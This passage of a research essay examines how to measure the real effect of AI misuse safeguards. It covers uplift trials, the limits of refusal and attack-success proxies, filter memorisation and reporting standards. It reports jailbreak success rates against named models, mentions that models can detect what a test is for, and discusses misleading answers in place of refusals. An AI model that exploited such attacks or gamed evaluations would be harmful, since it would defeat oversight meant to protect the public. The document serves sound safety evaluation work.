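People using a model can also score lower or higher than the model alone on the same questions. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology research, the best model alone scored 60.5% and novices with AI scored 42.2%, so the novices didn't get the full benefit of the models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. A few participants had found some of those questions online, which may account for part of their lead. Still,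 a developer can't treat a model's own score as an upper limit on what a person can do with it.

Neither study tested whether models with higher scores give people more help, since participants could choose among several models. In their review of earlier studies, Vaccaro and colleagues cite some evidence on this from an Anthropic evaluation on a biology task. The ratio of performance with AI to performance without it was 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5. Uplift rose with each newer model, but three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the review gives no sample size.

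Because trials are slow, Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from test scores with a regression of the form

U = β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ,

where U is the uplift ratio, B₁ to Bₙ are a model's scores on public tests, and the weights β come from past trials. Such a formula could help to decide which new models need a trial. It learns from differences between models, however, so it could badly misjudge a safeguard such as refusal training, whose removal barely changed knowledge scores in the tests by Dombrowski and colleagues.

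### The effect of AI and the effect of a safeguard

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends replacing the label "human uplift study" with a description that names the AI system, the outcome, the population and the alternative people would otherwise have. In both of the 2026 studies, the alternative was the internet without AI, so the studies estimate the effect of having AI. Estimating the effect of a safeguard requires the alternative to be the same AI without the safeguard.

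Comparing the two studies can't fill this gap, because one tested laboratory work and the other tested computer work. Novices gained little or nothing from AI in the study with the classifiers off, and a great deal in the study with safeguards in place. Attributing this difference to the safeguards would imply that they make AI more useful to novices, which is almost certainly wrong.

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty obtaining information despite the safeguards, and infer that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. The figure is weaker evidence than it appears. A language model read participants' written reflections and marked any that described a struggle with safeguards, and 89.6% is the share left unmarked. The suggested topics for the reflections included unhelpful or frustrating answers but not safeguards. The study's percentages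 for the AI condition also match counts out of 77, although only 57 people took part, so the analysis apparently counted some people more than once.

Even if 89.6% of users truly had no trouble, the study could not show how much the safeguards reduced success, because nobody used the same models without them. Many of the questions came from published tests of biology knowledge, and a well-designed safeguard might rightly allow them. But when the researchers gave the long virology task to four models without a human user, two refused most or all of the prompts. A participant who met such a refusal could switch to another model in the same tool, so users may have had no trouble even if some of the safeguards worked as intended.

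Zhang and colleagues also suggest that misleading answers may hinder people more than refusals do, because a refusal prompts a determined person to look elsewhere. Their trial had no arm that tested this. If they are right, a developer could reduce misuse by replacing refusals with misleading answers, but the refusal rate would fall, making the safeguards look weaker. The misleading answers would also harm innocent users who received them.

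### A trial with three arms

A trial of a safeguard needs three randomly assigned groups: people without AI, people with the AI but not the safeguard, and people with both. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing a person alone, the AI alone and a person with the AI. Testing the AI alone helps to determine whether people contribute anything or only pass on its answers, but it doesn't isolate the safeguard's effect.

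Researchers should record the proxy and the outcome in every arm, although refusals can't occur in the group without AI. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Arm | Harmful requests answered | People who complete the task |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 2% |
| AI without the safeguard | 90% | 6% |
| AI with the safeguard | 18% | 3% |

The safeguard cuts answers by 80%, completed tasks by 50%, and uplift by 75%, from 4 percentage points (6 minus 2) to 1 point (3 minus 2). A developer who had only the figure for answers would overstate the effect on completed tasks. The trial could also reveal a surrogate paradox, if completed tasks rose while answers fell.

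Researchers have to count everyone they assign to an arm in the results, including those who quit. Hong and colleagues did this by treating the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as not completing the tasks. This matters even more when testing a safeguard, because refusals may be why people quit. If researchers compared only those who stayed, the protected arm would contain unusually persistent people, and the safeguard would look less effective than it is.

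Participants also need realistic alternatives to the model being tested. Hong and colleagues blocked all AI tools except the ones they were testing, which was sensible for measuring the effect of those tools. In a trial of a safeguard, the same rule would prevent displacement to other tools. If a refused participant succeeds by switching to an open-weight model, that success should count when measuring the safeguard's effect.

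Getting answers from another participant is different because it happens only inside the trial. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that participants who know each other may share information, and that bonuses may tempt people to break the rules. If 10% of the protected arm effectively got the unprotected AI this way, the arm's completion rate would rise from 3% to 3.3%, and the measured safeguard effect would shrink from 3 points to 2.7.

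According to the same standard, AI in search engines can contaminate a group that is supposed to have no AI. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 people in the group without AI admitted to using it occasionally as a study aid, and excluding them from the analysis did not change the conclusions.

### How many people a trial needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in completion from p₁ to p₂, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each arm needs about

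n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. For a fall from 6% to 3%, this is

7.84 × (0.0564 + 0.0291) / 0.0009 ≈ 745,

or about 750 people per arm and 2,250 for three arms. That is almost 15 times as many as in the laboratory trial. With 76 people per arm, the chance of detecting the same fall would be about one in seven.

If each of the 2,250 people attended all 156 hours, the trial would take 351,000 hours of laboratory time. At $28 an hour, the lower of the two rates in the computer study, wages alone would cost nearly $10 million. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a 95% chance of detection because missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm. Reaching that level would require about 1,230 people per arm.

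The number depends heavily on the size of the difference and on how common success is.

| Difference to detect | People per arm |
|---|---|
| 6% to 3%, the safeguard effect in the example | about 750 |
| 6% to 4.5%, a safeguard half as effective | about 3,500 |
| 3% compared with 2%, the remaining uplift | about 3,800 |
| 68.8% compared with 55.3%, as in the cell culture task | about 200 |

A trial with 750 people per arm could thus show that the safeguard works, but probably not that the protected AI still adds some risk. A non-significant result would not be evidence that the remaining uplift is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing instead whether the effect is smaller than a limit set in advance. They give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect of concern. The laboratory trial is reassuring by that standard, because its interval ends at 2.62, but it would not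 reassure a regulator worried about a doubling.

The last row of the table suggests a cheaper trial, with an easier task or an intermediate step as the outcome. But either outcome would be another proxy. In the laboratory trial, AI helped people through the steps but did not clearly help them finish. A safeguard might likewise slow people down without stopping them.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue against seeking statistical power in such studies, because people and laboratory conditions vary too much. They recommend observing in detail how AI helps and where people get stuck. This could reveal why a safeguard fails, for example because people encounter it only after they have the information they need. It could not establish how many completed tasks the safeguard prevents, which a statistically powered trial is meant to estimate.

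### Has anyone randomised the safeguard?

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an earlier trial, a 2024 Anthropic study with 30 experts and three arms, on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The trial used two versions of Claude 3, one trained to be helpful, honest and harmless and the other trained only to be helpful. If one arm had no AI and the other two each had one version, the trial randomly assigned people to a model with or without refusal training, but the listing doesn't confirm this. The listing reports no significant uplift, and with about ten people per arm, the trial could have detected only a very large effect of the safeguard.

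The other studies do not measure the safeguard's effect. In cybersecurity, Vaccaro and colleagues list a test by Meta in which 62 volunteers attempted a hacking challenge, with no significant uplift from AI. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) varies the safeguards on biology assistants, but it compares the models' answers under different access and moderation conditions. Like the controlled tests described earlier, it does not measure what people would accomplish. None of these trials provides clear evidence of how many harmful tasks a safeguard prevents.

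### Harmless stand-in tasks

Romero-Severson and colleagues put safety first among their criteria for choosing a task to stand in for a dangerous one. The materials must be harmless, and no likely mistake should make them dangerous. The task should also resemble what the attacker of concern would do, divide into parts that people can attempt separately, and have results that don't depend on an observer's opinion.

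Their remaining criterion is that few or no people should succeed without AI, since otherwise there is little room for the AI to help. A safeguard trial also needs enough people to succeed with the unprotected AI, so that the safeguard has something to prevent. The core sequence in the laboratory trial met the first condition but not the second.

If a trial uses a harmless task as a stand-in for a dangerous one, a filter for dangerous biology should allow the participants' requests. It would rarely intervene, and the trial would find no effect. Researchers could adjust a copy of the filter to treat the stand-in subject as forbidden. They would then need to check, using written prompts and no participants, that the copy blocks stand-in requests about as often as the real filter blocks dangerous ones. Even if the rates match, refusal training might treat the two subjects differently.

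Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to check whether uplift on a stand-in task predicts uplift on the dangerous one. They describe each task with 18 numbers for features such as its complexity, the knowledge and materials it requires, and how reversible the harm would be. A weighted comparison of these numbers gives a similarity score S. Researchers would measure uplift on many pairs of tasks and estimate the chance that one task in a pair is a valid stand-in for the other:

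P(valid | S) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁S)).

In their worked example, a harmless and a dangerous biology task have a similarity of 0.78. With β₀ = 0.75 and β₁ = 1.59, the chance that the harmless task is a valid stand-in is 88%. These values are invented for illustration, and they distinguish poorly between good and bad stand-ins, since even a similarity of zero would give 68%. The example also sets a low standard for validity, a correlation of 0.25 between uplift on the two tasks, which means that uplift on one explains about 6% of the variation in uplift on the other. Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest a minimum of 25%.

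The larger difficulty is that the method requires measuring uplift on the dangerous task, which researchers cannot ethically do. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest starting with pairs of similar tasks and extending the results to less similar ones only after the predictions succeed. This is feasible if both tasks in each pair are harmless, but applying the results to a dangerous task would still be an extrapolation. They present the scheme as an example that still needs testing.

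For a safeguard, researchers would have to compare its effect on both tasks in each pair, as well as comparing uplift. Even if AI helps equally with both tasks, a filter might detect requests about one much more easily than requests about the other. Measuring each effect would require a trial with the safeguard on and off.

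## Checking a proxy against many past changes

A trial of one safeguard can't establish whether a proxy will predict the effect of the next, so a developer has to test intervention-level validity on many past changes. The direct test is to measure each change's effect on the proxy and on the outcome, then check whether the changes that moved the proxy more also moved the outcome more.

Schultzberg explains how to run such a test for AI products. His worked examples are about product metrics and his only real data are about news headlines, so his method may apply to misuse, though his numbers don't.

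His main example, with invented numbers, is again the customer support agent. The proxy is the share of replies that a language model grades as correct. The outcome is the share of customers whose problem is solved without a human or a second contact within seven days. For each of 200 past changes to the agent, the company has estimated the effect on the proxy in a laboratory test and the effect on the outcome in an experiment that gave the new version to a random group of users.

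### How noise hides a relationship

Both estimates contain random error, which makes the relationship look weaker than it is. The size of the distortion depends on the reliability of each estimate:

reliability = variance of the true effects / (variance of the true effects + variance of the error).

In the example, the true effects on the proxy have a variance of 4 and the error has a variance of 1, so the reliability is 4/5 = 0.8. For the outcome both variances are 0.09, which gives 0.5. If the squared correlation between the true effects is 0.6, the company will observe about

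0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

It might discard a useful proxy because its past experiments were small.

The remedy is to subtract the known error variance from the observed variance for both the proxy and the outcome. Schultzberg simulated records of 200 changes with a true squared correlation of 0.5 and as much noise as signal. The uncorrected estimates averaged 0.13, and the corrected estimates averaged 0.53.

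The correction works only if the company knows how noisy its estimates are. When the reported standard errors were 20% too small, the corrected figure averaged 0.34 instead of 0.60, which would make a company too cautious. Correlation between the errors in the two estimates is more dangerous. At a correlation of 0.5, the corrected figure rose to 0.98. The errors can be correlated when a company calculates the proxy and the outcome from the same user sessions. The correction also doesn't remove the bias from a grader that is less accurate in one arm than in the other.

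Noise also affects which proxy a developer should choose. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, studied 307 experiments on a recommendation system. They measure the quality of a proxy by how well its estimated effect tracks the true effect on the outcome:

quality = r / √(1 + error variance / variance of the true effects),

where r is the correlation between the true effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer can judge safeguards by how well volunteers do on a harmless stand-in task (r = 0.9) or by the attack success rate (r = 0.6). The volunteer study is small, so its error variance is three times the variance of the true effects, and its quality is 0.9/√4 = 0.45. The attack test uses thousands of prompts and has a ratio of only 0.1, which gives 0.57. The worse proxy is the better guide until the developer can afford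 more volunteers. With thirty times as many, the stand-in task would reach 0.86, while the attack success rate could never exceed 0.6.

### How pooling invents a relationship

A record can also make a useless proxy look good. Schultzberg's example of two pooled classes of change translates easily into safeguards. Suppose a developer's record contains equal numbers of filters and rounds of refusal training, with these invented effects:

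| | Average fall in attack success | Average fall in completed harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | 10 points | 5% |
| Refusal training | 40 points | 20% |

Within each class, the standard deviation is 5 points for the fall in attack success and 2.5 points for the fall in completed tasks, and the two falls are unrelated. As in Schultzberg's example, the class averages on each measure lie three of these standard deviations either side of the overall average, so the squared correlation across both classes is again 0.81.

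The developer has to choose between two new filters, one that lowers attack success by 5 points and one that lowers it by 15. The expected difference in the share of completed tasks they prevent is zero, but the line through the pooled record has a slope of 0.45, so it predicts that the second filter will prevent an extra 4.5%. The record shows that refusal training prevented more harm than filters did, but it contains no information about which filter is better.

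Schultzberg also simulated a milder case with two classes of changes, one meant to resemble prompt changes and the other model swaps. Their squared correlations were 0.72 and 0.02. Pooling them gave 0.27, which is not accurate for either class. A company that used the pooled record to approve changes in the model-swap class at a nominal error rate of 5% would have been wrong in 10.6% of its approvals.

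He advises companies to define the classes before looking at the results, and to check that the slope is the same in each class before combining them. That check can't find a division nobody has thought of. In another simulation, one change in five had a weaker relationship, and nothing in the record identified those changes. The estimated squared correlation was about right, at 0.34, but 26% of approvals were mistakes, when the rule was supposed to keep mistakes to 10% at most. Safeguards may well have hidden divisions like this, for instance between those that attackers learn to get round and those they don't.

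### From a relationship to a decision

A correlation does not show how much the proxy must improve before a company can approve a change without an outcome test. Schultzberg derives a rule from the risk of a wrong sign, which is the chance that a change that improved the proxy had no effect on the outcome or made it worse. Under this rule, the company skips the outcome test and approves the change only if that risk is at most, say, 10%.

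In the support example, the average change improves the proxy by 0.5 points and the outcome by 0.05 points. Given a measured proxy gain x, the best prediction of the effect on the outcome is

0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5).

The true effect varies around this prediction with a standard deviation of 0.22 points. For a gain of 2.94 points, the prediction is +0.28, about 1.28 standard deviations above zero, so there is a 10% chance that the true effect is zero or negative. The company therefore approves changes that gain at least 2.94 points, rejects those that lose at least 3.02, and runs an experiment on the rest. With this rule, it can decide on only about a fifth of the changes without an experiment, and on fewer when the proxy is weaker.

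| Squared correlation of the true effects | Gain needed for approval | Approved without an experiment | Rejected without an experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% |

These figures assume that the company knows the relationship exactly and that the effects follow a normal distribution. Schultzberg estimated the relationship from simulated records and set the limit at 5%. The resulting rule broke that limit for one in five records with 100 changes and for 6% of records with 400 changes.

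For a safeguard, the equivalent threshold would be the smallest fall in attack success at which the developer could be 90% sure that misuse had fallen too. A 10% limit on wrong signs restricts how often the developer errs, but not how much harm the errors do. If nine approved safeguards each prevent one serious case and a tenth causes twenty, the developer has kept to the limit, but there are eleven more serious cases than before.

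### Tests on real records

Schultzberg tried the method on 183 headline changes from experiments in which the website Upworthy had shown readers different headlines for the same article. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

The estimates had reliabilities of 0.93 for the proxy and 0.74 for the outcome, so noise could not have hidden a strong relationship. After correction, the squared correlation was 0.023. Under the rule, a change needed a gain of 134 points to be approved without an experiment. The largest possible gain was 100, so every change required an experiment.

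This is a weak test of proxies in general, because clarity is a poor stand-in for clicks and Schultzberg deliberately chose a mismatched pair. The test does show that the procedure can end without approving anything when the evidence is poor. He also sorted the changes into ten classes, but with 9 to 27 changes in each, he could neither find nor rule out a relationship within any of them.

A record of past experiments at Meta gave a much better result. In *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), the outcome was customers' failure to pay, which takes more than 60 days to observe, and the proxy was a model's prediction of it. Across 27 comparisons from 22 experiments, the squared correlation was 0.82 and the slope was 0.98, close to the ideal of 1. The company altered its published figures somewhat to protect confidential data. The proxy did well across interventions even though it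 was imprecise for individual customers, a combination that Schultzberg had shown to be possible in theory. When the researchers left out one comparison and predicted it from the others, the errors were still large. They therefore use the proxy to decide whether a change helps, and wait for the real outcome when they need to know by how much.

### Why agreement on direction can mislead

In the Meta record, the proxy and the outcome moved in the same direction in 23 of the 27 comparisons, or 85%. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) calls this share directional accuracy and recommends prioritizing it over correlation, because the direction decides whether a company releases a change. In 80 simulated experiments on advertising and video recommendations, the best proxies agreed with the true outcome 98.4% of the time on average.

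That figure is much less impressive given that the true outcome favoured release in all 50 advertising experiments and in 29 of the 30 video experiments. A company that released everything without measuring any proxy would have done just as well. The 50 advertising experiments were also random slices of a single trial, so they all test the same intervention and can't show whether the proxy distinguishes a good intervention from a bad one.

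This mistake is especially likely with safeguards because most of them probably do some good. Suppose that 95 of 100 past safeguards reduced misuse, 5 increased it, and the attack success rate fell for all 100. The proxy's directional accuracy would be 95%, even though it detected none of the five harmful safeguards. A developer should compare the proxy's accuracy with the accuracy of approving every safeguard, and report it separately for safeguards that reduced misuse and those that increased it. Amudala cites a study of 200 experiments at Netflix in which early predictions were consistent with later outcomes 95% of the time, but the precision of launch decisions was only 79%, which means that about one in five launches the proxy supported was a mistake.

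Amudala adds a check that counts a group of users as fragile if the proxy moves one way in that group and the outcome moves the other way overall. This could reveal a filter that stops casual users but lets persistent ones through. It would miss a safeguard that raises refusals in every group but leads one group to switch to a more dangerous tool, because the check doesn't include the outcome within each group.

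### What happens once the proxy decides

When a company starts approving changes on the proxy alone, it stops collecting the evidence that justified doing so. In the support example, it would run experiments only on changes between −3.02 and +2.94 points. If large gains in the proxy stopped helping customers, the remaining experiments could still give the same results as before. Schultzberg proves that data from the middle range are compatible with any error rate among the approved changes.

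He simulated such a failure, in which raising the proxy by more than 2 points made the outcome worse from the seventh round of changes onwards. The company kept approving about 19 of 150 changes per round, and 31% of those approvals were mistakes, three times the promised rate. A statistical monitor on the remaining experiments detected the problem in 1.7% of runs.

The company can remedy this by auditing a random sample of the approved changes, which means measuring their actual outcomes. Because the sample is random, it represents all the approved changes. When the company audited 40% of them, it detected the failure in 96% of runs, typically three or four rounds after the failure began. The audits need not delay a release, since the company can give the change to most users and keep a small random group on the old version.

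Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose a cheaper audit for language-model graders. They convert a grader's scores into estimates of a more expensive label, then use a small sample of true labels from each new system to check whether the conversion is still right on average. The conversion passed this check for three variants of the original system. For a fourth, which they had deliberately made unhelpful, the estimates were too high by 0.31, and the audit detected the error. The "true" labels came from GPT-5, so the study shows that the audit can detect disagreement with a stronger model. A developer could use the same method to check a grader of harmful answers, but it would not measure completed harm.

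Auditing a safeguard involves two obstacles that auditing a support agent doesn't. First, leaving a random group of users unprotected may be acceptable for a spam filter but indefensible for a filter on biological weapons. Second, the company may be unable to observe the outcome in the audited cases, and the audit is useful only if it can. Developers of misuse safeguards already base most decisions on proxies and have never had a record of outcomes, so they start in the position that Schultzberg warns companies not to drift into.

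### Tuning safeguards to the proxy

The simulated failure is an instance of Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) explains that, in the law's original version, statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. For example, a refusal rate may track misuse well until someone tries to raise it.

*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a talk at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, argues that developers who are optimising a proxy should check whether further improvements in it still bring matching improvements in the outcome, rather than whether the two are correlated. For example, a developer might find that lowering attack success from 60% to 30% prevented many harmful tasks, but that lowering it from 30% to 5% on the same test prevented none. The correlation over the whole range would still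 be high.

The pressure to optimise is strong. Gasser et al. (2026) write in *AI's Measurement Trap* that companies now organise whole development pipelines around benchmarks and safety audits, and that models can detect what a test is for.

Some evidence suggests that this has already distorted tests of safeguards. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten public filters on prompts from published collections and on 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the published prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points. Young suspects that some filters were trained on the published prompts. However, the new prompts were also of a different kind. Many presented a harmful request as business or research, so they may simply have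 been harder to recognise.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger drop. One widely used filter had a perfect F1 score on a test that overlapped with public data, but scored zero on prompts the researchers considered new to it. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The researchers attribute the drop to memorisation, but again the two tests may have differed in ways other than how familiar the prompts were.

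A developer can inflate a proxy without any memorisation by testing many versions of a filter and keeping the highest-scoring one. If 20 versions are equally good and each test result has a standard error of 1 point, the top scorer will appear to be about 1.9 points better than the average. Testing it again on fresh prompts removes this error. But if the filter really has become better at the test and the improvement no longer prevents harm, the developer needs outcome data to detect this.

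### What a record of past safeguards would need

To apply the method to misuse, a developer would need a set of safeguards of the same kind, each with a measured effect on the proxy and on completed harmful tasks. The developer should estimate both effects by comparing results with the safeguard on and off, on separate data and with known margins of error. The next safeguard must also resemble the past ones, which Schultzberg calls the strongest assumption in his paper. This assumption is harder to defend for safeguards than for support agents because attackers learn from each safeguard they meet.

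The record should include safeguards that the developer tested and abandoned. Companies usually release only changes that passed an earlier check, so their logs contain only changes that improved the proxy. Schultzberg shows that this selection can make the proxy look stronger than it is, even though it narrows the range of proxy gains. In his example, the company kept only changes with above-average proxy results. The correction for noise then subtracted more variance than the record contained, and the squared correlation was estimated as 1 when its true value was 0.6. A statistician can correct this only if they know what the earlier check was.

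The outcomes are hard to collect, even for common kinds of misuse. Darmon and colleagues also tried to measure how many accounts on a messaging platform were running scams. Experts had reviewed about 42,000 of more than a million accounts, mostly from a queue of flagged content. Of the reviewed accounts, 31.9% were scams, but weighting the sample to resemble the whole platform lowered the estimate to 3.0%. With the same weights, three candidate proxies detected only 17% to 32% of the scams, and the researchers rejected all three. A record of past safeguard changes that took its outcomes from flagged accounts would have the same sampling bias.

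The published work on safeguards described so far doesn't provide such a record, because none of it clearly measures how many harmful tasks even one safeguard prevents. A company may hold better data privately.

Building a record from trials would be expensive. Darmon and colleagues consider fewer than five past cases unreliable, and advise extra care with margins of error when there are fewer than about 30. Suppose a developer ran 30 trials with 45,000 participants in total. In each trial, 750 people would use the AI with a safeguard and 750 without, with typical completion rates of 3% and 6%. Each trial would measure the safeguard's effect with a standard error of about 1.07 percentage points. If the true effects of the 30 safeguards had a standard deviation of 1 point, the reliability of the outcome would be 1/(1 + 1.07²) ≈ 0.47. A true squared correlation of 0.6 between the proxy and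 the outcome would then appear as about 0.28, even if the proxy were measured perfectly.

Fraud and spam are more promising places to start, because they are frequent, a company can observe at least some of the results, and leaving a safeguard off for a small group does limited damage. A record of past changes to spam filters could establish whether the attack success rate predicts the effect of the next one. It would be a mistake to judge a filter on biological weapons by that record, because the relationship may differ between types of misuse. Pooling data from different types can lead to the same mistake.

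## What a safeguard report should contain

Developers of misuse safeguards rarely have outcome data, but they can report their tests so that readers can judge how much the results show. Each practice below guards against a particular error.

| Practice | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Name the outcome and the proxy separately | Readers take a fall in harmful answers for an equal fall in harm |
| State the comparison and the population | The effect of a new model, or of having AI at all, passes for the safeguard's effect |
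| Give raw counts with the safeguard on and off | Blocking requests that would have failed anyway counts as a benefit |
| Include harmless requests | Refusing everything passes for recognising harm |
| Credit each component separately | A filter gets credit for the model's own refusals |
| Fix the number of attempts and the success criterion in advance | The developer picks the most flattering result afterwards |
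| Check the grader in both arms | A change in wording passes for a change in harm |
| Report the attackers' effort | A result for people who try once passes for a result for persistent people |
| Give the evidence that changes in the proxy predict changes in the outcome | A measure that ranks models well passes for one that can judge safeguards |
| List what nobody tested | Readers take silence for safety |

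### Stating the claim

A working group of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, is developing reporting methods for biological evaluations. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) distinguishes what an evaluation examines from what its findings can establish. An evaluation may examine a model, a configured system, a set of safeguards, or how access to AI changes what people can do, and each type of evaluation supports different conclusions.

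*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives a template for any well-founded claim from a trial: in a stated population and task, assigning people to an AI condition caused an estimated change in a human outcome, compared with a stated alternative, over a stated period. Claims that don't fit this template usually go further than the study allows. "Our filter blocks 95% of biological misuse" doesn't fit because it names no alternative, population or period.

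A safeguard report should state which version of the service each result covers. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends a separate result for each major way a model is offered, because a company may use different safeguards on different platforms and access tiers. Suppose a hypothetical company's chat app receives 80% of harmful requests and its API receives the rest, and attacks succeed 5% of the time in the app and 40% of the time through the API. The average success rate is 12%, but an attacker who can choose between them will use the API and succeed 40% of the time.

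### Counts and baselines

Percentages can hide what a safeguard did. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 15 safeguards against 19 attacks and gave each attack the same number of queries with and without the safeguard. They summarise a safeguard by its average percentage reduction in attack success:

average over attacks of (success without − success with) / success without.

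In an invented example, a safeguard cuts one attack from 2 successes to 1 and another from 90 to 81. The reductions are 50% and 10%, which average 30%, but total successes fall only 11%, from 92 to 82. Both the 30% and the 11% are correct, and a reader who has the counts can calculate either.

Reporting a baseline without any attack is just as important. For theirs, Luo and Han sent 100 harmful requests and counted how many got at least one harmful answer.

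| Attempts per request | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 46% | 7% | 5% |
| 15 | 83% | 56% | 7% | 5% |
| 36 | 94% | 63% | 8% | 6% |
| 80 | 98% | 67% | 11% | 9% |

With 80 attempts, one automated attack succeeded on 87% of requests to GPT-4o and 12% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Plain requests had already succeeded 11% and 9% of the time, so the attack added 76 points for GPT-4o and 3 for Claude Sonnet 4. A family of older attacks succeeded 0% of the time on GPT-4o, which was worse than simply asking five times. A developer who tested only those older attacks would have concluded that the model never gave harmful answers.

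Nguyen and colleagues recommend that researchers who allow an attack five answers per request also send the unchanged request both once and five times. They also recommend stating which cases each average covers. Across their eight attacks, the usefulness grader gave a mean success rate of 26.8%, which falls to 24.7% if the average includes requests sent without an attack.

GovAI also asks for refusal rates on harmless prompts. A developer should report separate rates for ordinary requests and for harmless ones that resemble harmful requests, since the two rates can differ several-fold. Luo and Han instead measured how often a language model rated the protected system's answers to normal instructions above a reference model's. This rate reflects a general loss of quality, but it could stay almost unchanged even if a safeguard refused most questions about, say, laboratory safety.

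A developer can credit each component separately by counting the filter's blocks apart from the model's refusals, as the study of filter shares did. It should also test the complete set of safeguards, because results from testing each one alone don't reliably predict how they work together.

### Fixing the test in advance

The number of attempts allowed can change which attack looks more dangerous. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues initially allowed one attack a single answer per request and another up to 25. The first attack succeeded on 32% of requests and the second on 64%. When both were limited to five answers, the first attack's success rate rose to 66% and the second's fell to 16%. The change also reduced the second attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. Still, a developer who could choose the settings after seeing the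 results could present either attack as the minor one.

The trial guidelines recommend choosing one primary outcome and publishing the plan before collecting data. Researchers who later change the outcome should report both analyses. The reason is partly arithmetic. Suppose a safeguard does nothing, and its developer tries ten independent combinations of grader and attempt limit. The chance that at least one shows a significant benefit by luck is

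1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 22%.

Combinations that reuse the same answers would be correlated, which lowers the 22% figure but doesn't remove the problem. The guidelines also propose a stricter threshold for new causal claims, p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, which would reduce the 22% to about 2.5%. Trials with people would then need more participants. Detecting a fall in completion from 6% to 3% would take about 1,260 people per arm instead of 750.

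The plan has to define success. Nguyen and colleagues list four possible meanings: the answer breaks a policy, the model doesn't refuse, the answer gives useful help, or someone completes the task. The right definition depends on the harm. A harassing message does its damage as soon as someone sends it, whereas technical instructions are dangerous only if they are correct enough to use.

A grader whose overall rate matches the experts' rate may still be inaccurate. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are harmful. A grader that misses 5 of them and wrongly flags 5 harmless ones reports the correct rate, 10%. If a safeguard then stopped the 5 harmful answers that the grader had missed, the grader would still report 10%, and the safeguard would seem useless. Developers therefore need to compare the grader's and experts' verdicts on each answer. Nguyen and colleagues suggest labelling both the answers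 on which graders disagree and a representative sample of the whole set. They also want a grader's consistency reported separately from its accuracy, since a grader can make the same mistake every time.

### Effort, evidence and gaps

A single success rate is a poor measure of what persistent attackers can achieve, so Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting successes against the number of attempts. They also recommend counting queries to the tested model, helper models and graders separately, because two attacks that obtain the same number of answers can differ greatly in the resources they use. The report should also include testers' hours and any estimate of monetary cost, such as FAR.AI's for universal jailbreaks. Another useful item, from GovAI, is how the model performs once someone has bypassed its safeguards.

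To show whether changes in the proxy predict changes in the outcome, the developer should report how many comparable past safeguards have recorded effects on both, and whether anyone still audits a random sample. For misuse, an accurate count will usually be zero. The test still has some value in that case, but reporting the zero stops readers from treating a fall in attack success as a fall in harm.

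A developer can more easily list what it has not tested if it has a complete inventory of its safeguards. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts safeguards into system safeguards, which stop people with access from getting harmful behaviour; access safeguards, which keep dangerous people out; and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other two effective over time. The developer can say whether it tested each kind. GovAI observes that current evaluations mostly cover model-level safeguards and leave out the rest, such as access controls and monitoring after release.

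### What existing standards ask for

No existing standard covers the whole list, partly because the standards serve different purposes.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a checklist for how the reports that companies publish with new models describe tests of chemical and biological knowledge and skill. Its items cover which safety measures were active during testing, whether anyone compared an automatic grader with people or other graders, and how results changed under other conditions. They also cover what finding would overturn the report's conclusion and whether the company registered that condition beforehand. Readers can use the item on safety measures to identify reports that give results only with safeguards on. But STREAM assesses how clearly a company reports a capability test, so a company could satisfy every item without estimating what any safeguard does.

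AISI's safeguard principles have five steps. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes the safeguards it plans to use, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans regular reassessment, and decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify its claim. Developers can use these steps to judge whether a service meets a requirement, which is the right question for a release decision. Measuring how much the safeguards contribute, however, requires a test with them off.

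The FAR.AI standard is a pass mark. Timm and colleagues require reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no one can reliably use a known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks to get practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. This gives companies a clear target, but it does not measure how much a safeguard reduced misuse, which may differ widely between two services that pass.

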